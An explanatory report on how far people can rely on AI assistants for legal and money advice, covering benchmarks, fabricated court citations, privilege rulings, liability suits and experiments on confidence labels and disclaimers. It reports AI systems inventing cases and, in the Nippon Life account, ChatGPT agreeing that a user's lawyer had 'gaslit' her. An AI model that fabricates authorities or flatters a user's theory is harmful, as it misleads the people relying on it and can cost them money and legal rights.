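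Other errors come from misreading the person's situation. *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on multi-turn legal consultations, lists some typical ones. A model may treat a dispute over a bonus as a claim for unpaid wages and give procedural advice for the wrong claim. It may merge two separate periods of employment into one, or fail to mention the risk of losing. It may also ask questions that fill out the client's theory instead of exploring what the other side would say. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring answers to simulated requests for legal help and found that models often failed to connect events with their legal consequences or to ask about the evidence a claim would need.

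A model built for law isn't necessarily better than a general one. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compared 26 systems on employment law. The best general models scored 0.61 out of 1, while earlier legal models scored around 0.29. The researchers' own specialised model did best, at 0.68. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found invented or false content in 17% to 33% of answers from research tools sold to lawyers, though the products have probably improved since.

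### Would people act on the advice?

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked UK adults how confident they would feel acting on advice about traffic, planning and property law. Each person read 18 cases, half with advice from GPT-4o and half from a lawyer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The researchers told half of the 100 participants in the first experiment who had written each answer, but told none of the 78 new participants in the second.

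| | Average rating of GPT-4o's advice | Average rating of lawyers' advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, author hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, author named | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, author hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the author, they were slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice. When they did know, the difference was small enough to be chance, so learning that an AI had written the advice didn't put them off. In a third experiment, another 110 people could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance, so readers may have noticed a difference in style and preferred the AI's.

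These ratings measure how convincing the advice was, not how good it was. Participants had no real dispute at stake. The lawyers were unpaid and had to keep their answers short. In one case, someone building a fence said the council had rejected their metal design and told them to use plain timber. GPT-4o advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the usual rules don't restrict its colour or material. (There are exceptions for listed buildings, conservation areas and national parks.) Someone who followed GPT-4o's advice might have given up a fence without ever learning that they were entitled to build it.

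### Invented cases in court

The best-documented legal error is the invented court case. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK alone.

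Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 of the 1,492, or 59%, came from people without lawyers, while 587 involved lawyers.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. That same month, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of someone without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases, and ordered them to pay legal fees and costs. A client whose lawyer files fake cases may escape the fine, but someone without a lawyer has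 to pay it themselves.

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many such cases, all things considered. A very rough calculation supports this. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025, or around 155,000 a year. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11% before generative AI to 17% afterwards. If one in five of those plaintiffs used AI to write their complaint, there would be about 5,000 AI-assisted complaints a year in federal courts alone. By comparison, the 885 entries cover all US courts over more than three years.

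But the database can't be used to calculate an error rate. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those in cases that ended before a judge commented on them. It also can't show how often AI helps, because it doesn't record accurate filings or people whom an assistant correctly advised not to sue.

The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI, though the later figure may rise as he finds more decisions. A fall would still be encouraging, because AI use in court seems to be growing. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study of civil suits filed in two California counties in 2026. More than a third of the suits that weren't about debt collection showed signs of AI writing.

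### Does AI help people who have no lawyer?

As with financial questions, many people who ask an assistant about the law would otherwise have no professional help. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a litigant named Zhong calls AI "a game changer" for people with no legal training who speak English as a second language. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom says that licensing lawyers protects the public from bad legal services but also limits access and can prop up lawyers' earnings. People without lawyers often face institutions that have them, such as banks.

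There is little sign so far that assistants help these people win in court. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the results of a study of US federal civil cases by Levy and Shah:

| Outcome for people without lawyers | Before AI | Since AI became common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| Case settled | About 20% | About 23% |
| Person won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

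These percentages don't show how many more people are suing. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that lawsuits filed without a lawyer have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular. If 100 cases became 190, settlements would rise from about 20 to 44, and dismissals from about 60 to 120. More people would get something from suing, even if some settlements were small, but more would also spend months on a case that was dismissed. Defendants would also have to answer more weak claims.

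In Cohen-Sasson's study, judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI writing and 53.6% of those without, eDiscovery Today reports. AI may not have caused the difference, since someone who would never have sued without an assistant may have a weaker case than someone who would have sued anyway. The method for detecting AI may also have misclassified some complaints. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that detectors too often flag text by non-native English speakers and miss most paraphrased AI text.

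Court records also leave out most of the ways an assistant could help. A tenant who used one to understand an eviction notice, or to write a letter that recovered a deposit, may never have gone to court.

### Are chats with an assistant confidential?

People can tell their lawyers damaging facts because attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing either of them to reveal what they said. The first US ruling on whether this privilege protects chats with an AI assistant went against the user. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to outline his defence. When FBI agents arrested him, they seized about 31 documents recording the chats.

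In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to disclose users' data to the authorities. Heppner had also acted without his lawyers' direction, and sending the chats to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. Rakoff added that any privileged information from Heppner's lawyers lost its protection once he typed it into Claude. Someone who pastes their lawyer's letter into an assistant for a second opinion could therefore lose the letter's protection too.

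Other courts have been more protective. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight rulings in about four months. In several, courts used the *work product* rule, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit, to protect the chats of people representing themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that programs such as ChatGPT "are tools, not persons", so using one doesn't reveal anything to the opponent. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court distinguished Heppner's situation from that of someone who acts as their own lawyer.

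A person with no lawyer may therefore have more protection than someone who has a lawyer but consults an assistant on their own. No appeal court had reviewed these rulings when Baker Donelson wrote, and the rulings don't bind other courts. The work product rule also wouldn't normally cover someone who asked about an employment contract before any prospect of a dispute.

### What protection comes with a professional?

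Confidentiality is only one of the protections a client gets from a professional. The table gives two examples, though the rules vary by country and, for US lawyers, by state.

| | UK financial adviser | US lawyer | General assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Recommend something suitable for the client | Be competent, loyal and discreet | No professional duty to the user |
| Insurance against mistakes | Compulsory | Optional in most states | None that the user can count on |
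| Where to complain | Free ombudsman, which can award compensation | State authority, which can discipline the lawyer | The company |
| If the provider can't pay | A national scheme may pay, up to a limit | State funds usually cover theft but not bad advice | No equivalent scheme |

US investment advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty and care, and EU rules require investment advice to suit the client. But the US has no national equivalent of the UK's financial ombudsman, and the US fund for customers of failed brokerages doesn't cover losses from bad advice. In England and Wales, solicitors' firms must have insurance, and clients can complain to a legal ombudsman.

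These protections usually depend on who gave the advice. Someone whose UK adviser tells them to move their pension into an unsuitable fund can complain to the ombudsman, but they generally can't if the same advice came from an AI assistant, because the ombudsman handles complaints about regulated financial firms.

The companies' rules put more of the risk on users. OpenAI's usage policy restricts licensed advice, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that a ban in the terms of service is a disclaimer that shifts blame, not a safeguard built into the product. ChatGPT still helps people with legal problems, so the ban may help OpenAI defend itself afterwards more than it prevents bad advice. Consumer software terms also commonly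 limit what the company has to pay, although consumer law can override some of these limits.

When prosecutors in the Heppner case asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one. That recommendation is useful to people who can afford a lawyer, but those who can't may reasonably keep asking Claude. If its advice is wrong, the warning won't help them recover the money they lose.

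### Can anyone make the company pay?

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is an early test of whether an AI company is liable for legal advice, but the user's opponent brought the suit. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, so she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case.

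According to the complaint described in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the court denied the motion and she then used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit. Nippon says it faced more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation. If this account is accurate, the harm began when ChatGPT's answers led her to reject correct advice from a human. It would also show an assistant building up a client's theory instead of testing it.

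*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

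OpenAI argues that ChatGPT improves access to justice but can't have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Kalish thinks OpenAI is contradicting itself, but the two claims are compatible, since a legal textbook can be very useful without intending anything. Nippon's better reply is that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it makes, whether or not the tool can intend anything.

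Nippon's licensing claim against OpenAI may depend on which Illinois law it sued under. Illinois has one law against unlicensed people practising law and another, from 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the second the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under the first. Stanford Law School finds the other claims more promising because they don't require a court to decide that an AI can practise law. Nippon would instead need to show that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced baseless filings that harmed someone else.

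A victory for Nippon wouldn't necessarily help users who lost money by following bad advice. It could leave some of them worse off, because Nippon also wants a permanent ban on ChatGPT giving legal advice to individuals. The ban would protect insurers from baseless motions but take help away from tenants and employees who have no lawyer.

Users have also sued, but the cases furthest along rest mainly on product liability law. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI that allege ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous (Austin, 2026, *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*). In a separate suit, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

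Even if these users win, someone who lost their savings may not benefit. US product liability law mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and courts usually don't extend it to purely financial losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost through a bad decision.

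New laws could give users a more direct way to recover their losses. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Much would depend on what counts as posing, because an assistant that says it isn't a lawyer might comply with the ban even if it then drafts a legal claim and gives bad advice.

### Why recourse against professionals is limited too

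To be compensated for a loss, a client usually has to show that the professional was careless or broke a specific duty, such as the duty to give suitable advice. An adviser who carefully recommends a sound fund owes nothing if the market falls.

Clients also have to notice the mistake in time. The UK's financial ombudsman generally requires a complaint within six years of the advice, or within three years of when the client should have realised there was a problem, if that is later. Someone who discovers after 20 years that their fund was unsuitable may face a dispute over whether they should have noticed sooner. In the US, a client who sues a lawyer for mishandling a case usually has to prove that they would otherwise have won it. A client with a good but uncertain claim might be unable to prove this, even if the lawyer plainly missed a deadline.

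Punishing a professional doesn't necessarily compensate the client either. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. In one case, a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer who had relied on fake citations and ordered him to pay the opposing lawyers up to $10,000 in costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). None of that money was for his own clients, who lost their lawyer.

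### How much is recourse worth?

Even an uncertain chance of compensation reduces the average cost of an error. In the earlier investment example, the advice had a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost $20,000. Suppose a human adviser is wrong equally often, but a client who gets bad advice has a 40% chance of winning a complaint and recovering 75% of the loss. (These figures are invented.) On average, the client gets back 30% of the loss.

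| | Assistant | Adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the advice is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Average loss from a mistake, after compensation | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $700 |
| Worth of a check that catches half the errors | $500 | $350 |

The assistant's user therefore has more reason to check the advice, even though the advice is no more likely to be wrong. The assistant would have to be wrong only 3.5% of the time for its user to have the same expected loss as the adviser's client. But the right to complain is worth only $300 here, which is what the adviser charged for an hour in the earlier example. If only 10% of badly advised clients won compensation, that right would be worth $75, and a small difference in accuracy or price could easily matter more.

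Recourse is worth more than these averages suggest to someone who couldn't afford the loss. A $15,000 award may make little difference to a wealthy investor but could save another person's retirement. The risk of having to pay compensation also gives professionals a reason to be careful, although it can make them too cautious. A lawyer worried about complaints may decline a difficult but deserving case, and the person who brought it may then turn to an AI assistant.

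If people would otherwise guess, having no recourse against the assistant isn't a reason to avoid it, because they can't claim compensation for following their own bad judgement either.

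## What helps people rely on an assistant to the right degree?

People who couldn't recover a loss have more reason to catch an assistant's errors before acting on them. Developers can help by showing how likely an answer is to be right, adding a warning or making people pause. Many of these measures lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but that isn't enough, because rejecting every answer would do the same. A useful measure must also leave people accepting at least as many right answers, and few measures have done both in experiments.

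### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability it gave to "C" and treat that as its confidence in that answer. Users don't normally see this number, so they have to judge the answer by its prose.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They tended to overestimate, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

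Some of this overconfidence is understandable. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to an assistant that is usually right would expect better. When the explanations opened with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

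Well-calibrated confidence doesn't always help users decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant is right on 75 of 100 questions and says it is "75% sure" of every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of how serious this weakness can be. A model with well-calibrated confidence cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, but loses more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold about 23 wrong ones and at least 38 right ones.

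The same paper cites a 2024 study of 30 combinations of models and tasks, in which a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

The simplest confidence indicator is a phrase, but people react very differently to similar phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports tests in which people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's". Many speakers would use the last two phrases interchangeably. The published percentages are all multiples of four, so perhaps only 25 people judged each phrase, but the gap between 52% and 92% is still large.

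Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI that was wrong on half the questions, and they could search the web. For two of the groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the AI's answers.

| What people saw | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were right |
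| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but..." or similar | 78% | 68% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." or similar | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They also made people less inclined to use the system, with an average rating of 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for answers without hedges.

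The researchers placed the hedges at random, so whether an answer had a hedge was unrelated to whether it was wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%). The hedges may therefore have made them warier of the AI in general. That was useful here because the AI was wrong half of the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, general wariness would mostly lead people to reject right answers.

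### High, medium and low confidence

An indicator should help more if it appears beside the answers that are wrong. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then chose again. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

On eight puzzles the label fitted the suggestion: high confidence when it was right, low when it was wrong. Seeing the suggestions raised accuracy on these puzzles by 20 percentage points. On seven others the labels were the wrong way round, and accuracy rose by only two points. People accepted wrong suggestions that came with high confidence and rejected right ones that came with low confidence. (The other five suggestions had medium confidence.)

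The 20-point gap is probably close to the most that such labels could achieve. On the eight puzzles with fitting labels, every "high" suggestion was right and every "low" one was wrong. No real assistant can offer labels that reliable, and even under the usual meaning of calibration, one in ten answers marked "90% sure" should be wrong. The study also had no group without labels, so it shows that good labels are better than bad ones, but not that they are better than none. And because the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, differences between the puzzles could explain part of the gap.

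Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.5 versus 1.9 out of 4). This could tempt developers to make their assistants sound more confident than is justified. An assistant that expresses uncertainty might lose users to one that doesn't, even if its users make better decisions.

### Uncertainty about steps and words

A single confidence label for a whole answer can hide that one sentence is solid and the next is a guess. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that scored the main claim and each argument for or against it. The fourth saw each word shaded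 red, darker where the model's choice of word was less certain.

| What people saw | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty information | 67% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each argument | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% |

No version made people detectably more accurate. Shading words to encourage caution made people agree with the AI more. One problem is that this shading measures doubt about wording. A word may be shaded because the model gave "large" and "big" similar probabilities, even if the underlying fact is not in doubt. A false figure the model has learned may get a high probability and so go unshaded. Readers could reasonably have taken the lack of shading as reassurance that the figure was right.

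The diagram's drawback was that it led people to check less. People who saw it opened the AI's links on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They may have felt that studying the diagram was a form of checking. But a mistaken argument can look as orderly in a diagram as a sound one, and the scores came from the model itself. Models often assign too much confidence to wrong answers.

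### A label can matter as much as the truth

Warren and colleagues followed their survey of AI users with an experiment on 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block or taking a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. One wrong answer was to water the plant every day, and another was a starting dose of the drug five times too high.

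Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, a row of source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

People who saw some sign of confidence rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when the confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The level of confidence shown therefore affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small.

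The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust once people knew whether the answer was right. This doesn't count against the indicators, because an indicator has to help before the truth is known. Over time, users could also learn whether its warnings deserve attention, but this experiment couldn't measure that because each person saw only one answer. It also measured opinions about a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed the advice.

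People were more sceptical of the medical answers, whichever indicator they saw. The higher stakes could explain this, but some of the scepticism may have come from the wording, because every medical answer told the reader to consult a healthcare professional. The correct gardening and physics answers gave no such advice except in the low-confidence wording group.

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to. A confidence indicator should therefore show what it measures, for example "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong".

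### Disclaimers, highlights and missing conclusions

Bo and colleagues compared three measures in their experiment with 400 people. The first was a fixed disclaimer that told people to verify the information because the AI might not know their full situation. The second highlighted words the model was uncertain about. The third removed the AI's conclusion but left its reasoning, so people had to work out the recommendation themselves.

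The table gives results for difficult reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, only for cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 100 hypothetical disagreements in which the assistant is right 90 times.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) |
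| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 31 | 6 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 26 | 4 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 43 | 4 |
| No stated conclusion | 58% | 63% | 38 | 4 |

Highlighting would save the person from about two wrong answers but lead them to reject a dozen more right ones. The increase in rejected right answers could be due to chance, but if it is real, the harm would outweigh the benefit for almost any everyday question. Only the disclaimer led people both to reject more wrong answers and to accept more right ones. Bo and colleagues found that it significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, although they tested several measures without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance result.

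The disclaimer and the other two measures had no clear benefit when people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Leaving out the final step of the AI's calculation made people less likely to move towards a helpful estimate at all (67%, compared with 91% for ordinary advice), perhaps because they didn't think finishing the calculation was worth the effort.

On the reasoning questions, people's confidence also rose more after they made the wrong choice about the AI's advice than after they made the right one. So feeling more confident after reading an answer is poor evidence that relying on it was wise.

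### Why the same warning on every answer can't produce calibration

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help people identify which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose an assistant is right on 95 of 100 questions and a person accepts 90% of its answers. If a warning lowers this to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, the person accepts 0.5 fewer wrong answers on average, but also 9.5 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

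The disclaimer's success on the reasoning questions doesn't contradict this. A warning can prompt people to reread an argument, and they may then notice that its conclusion doesn't follow. Looking at a jar for longer won't show them the beans hidden in the middle, which would explain why the disclaimer helped on only one of the tasks. This also suggests that a disclaimer will do little for someone who asks about pension rules and can't judge the answer without looking something up.

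Participants saw advice on only four questions, so they had little time to get used to the disclaimer. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. Major assistants already tell users that the assistant can make mistakes, and people still accept wrong answers.

A selective warning could help much more. Suppose five of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, and it marks ten answers as doubtful, including three of the wrong ones. The error rate is then 30% among the marked answers and about 2% among the others. In the earlier dishwasher example, checking was worthwhile when more than 3.1% of answers were wrong, so the buyer could check only the marked answers and still catch three of the five errors. But the temperature of a roast chicken was worth checking at an error rate of just 0.2%, so the cook should look it up whether or not the assistant marks the answer.

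### Help that depends on the user's trust

A developer could also adjust the help to the person rather than the answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people work through 30 problems with an AI. Graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

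Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they later accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then gave people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both helped, but showing them all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. One test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. The table again covers only questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

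| | Same help for everyone | Help adjusted to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answers right when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

These results are among the most encouraging for any measure, because people made fewer mistakes of both kinds. But each group had only 20 to 30 people. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may have contributed to the explanation's effect.

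A pause did help on its own in one case. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after they saw the AI's answer reduced their mistakes. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking made no clear difference. (The AI wasn't doing any extra thinking, so an assistant that showed this message would be misleading its users.)

The method would be harder to use outside the laboratory. The researchers tried to infer people's trust from how the interaction went, but their best estimates matched the reported ratings only moderately well and often missed the moments when trust was very high or low. An assistant could ask users to rate their trust after every answer, but few would put up with that. People at home also rarely find out immediately whether an answer was right.

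High trust is sometimes justified. In the main experiments, the AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, so people had good reason to doubt it. But if an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who rates their trust in it at nine out of ten is judging it well, and repeatedly giving that user reasons to doubt its answers could do more harm than good.

### Assistants that ask first

None of these measures helps when an answer is correct in general but wrong for the person asking. An assistant could prevent some of these errors by asking for missing facts, such as where a tenant lives or whether an old pension has a guarantee. Answering takes the user's time, so asking makes more sense for a pension transfer than for a recipe.

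Questions help only if the assistant asks the right ones and understands the replies. The AI that advised fictional investors sometimes misread their preferences, and models in tests of legal consultations sometimes didn't ask about the other side's case. A user can partly make up for this by asking the assistant which facts would change its answer.

### What a user can do

Users can't redesign an assistant, but they can change how they use it. The evidence for the main steps varies:

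| Step | Has anyone tested it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the key facts at their original source | Partly, in experiments with links and web search | Better at catching errors, but people still missed many |
| Supply personal details | Yes, for the quality of money advice | Better advice, with some gaps left |
| Get an independent second answer | Only as a correlation | People who used more AI sources were more accurate |
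| Pay for expertise | Few direct comparisons, mostly small or by interested parties | Unclear |

**It helps to check the facts that would change the decision.** In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI answers nearly always searched the web and got 74% of the questions right. People given unhedged answers from an AI that was wrong half the time got 64%. This shows that ordinary people can find facts for themselves, although if the AI had been right 95% of the time, they would have done better to accept its answers. The best place to look is the original source, such as a fund's fee schedule. A hedge from the assistant is a good reason to check, but these facts are worth checking even when it sounds confident.

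**Supplying personal details can help.** Choukhmane and colleagues got better financial advice from an assistant with a prompt that included the person's full finances. The prompt changed several things at once, so the details may explain only part of the improvement, and the test measured the advice rather than what people did with it. Useful details include age, income, debts, job security and the country or state whose rules apply. Someone in a legal dispute should be more careful about what they share, because a court may let the other side read the chat.

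**Asking a second assistant** is an easy way to check an answer, but the results of *The Decision to Verify* leave its benefit uncertain. It is probably best to ask the original question without mentioning the first answer, so that the second assistant can't simply agree with it. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the person knows which points to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both assistants may have learned the same mistake.

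**Expert advice is worth paying for when an error would be hard to undo.** This is mostly because the possible loss is large and an expert might notice something the client left out. Experts can be misled by AI too, as the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment were, even though they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If a client brings an adviser only the assistant's summary, it may be missing a crucial fact. The adviser's check will be more independent if the client brings the original pension statement or contract and asks for a recommendation before sharing the assistant's answer.
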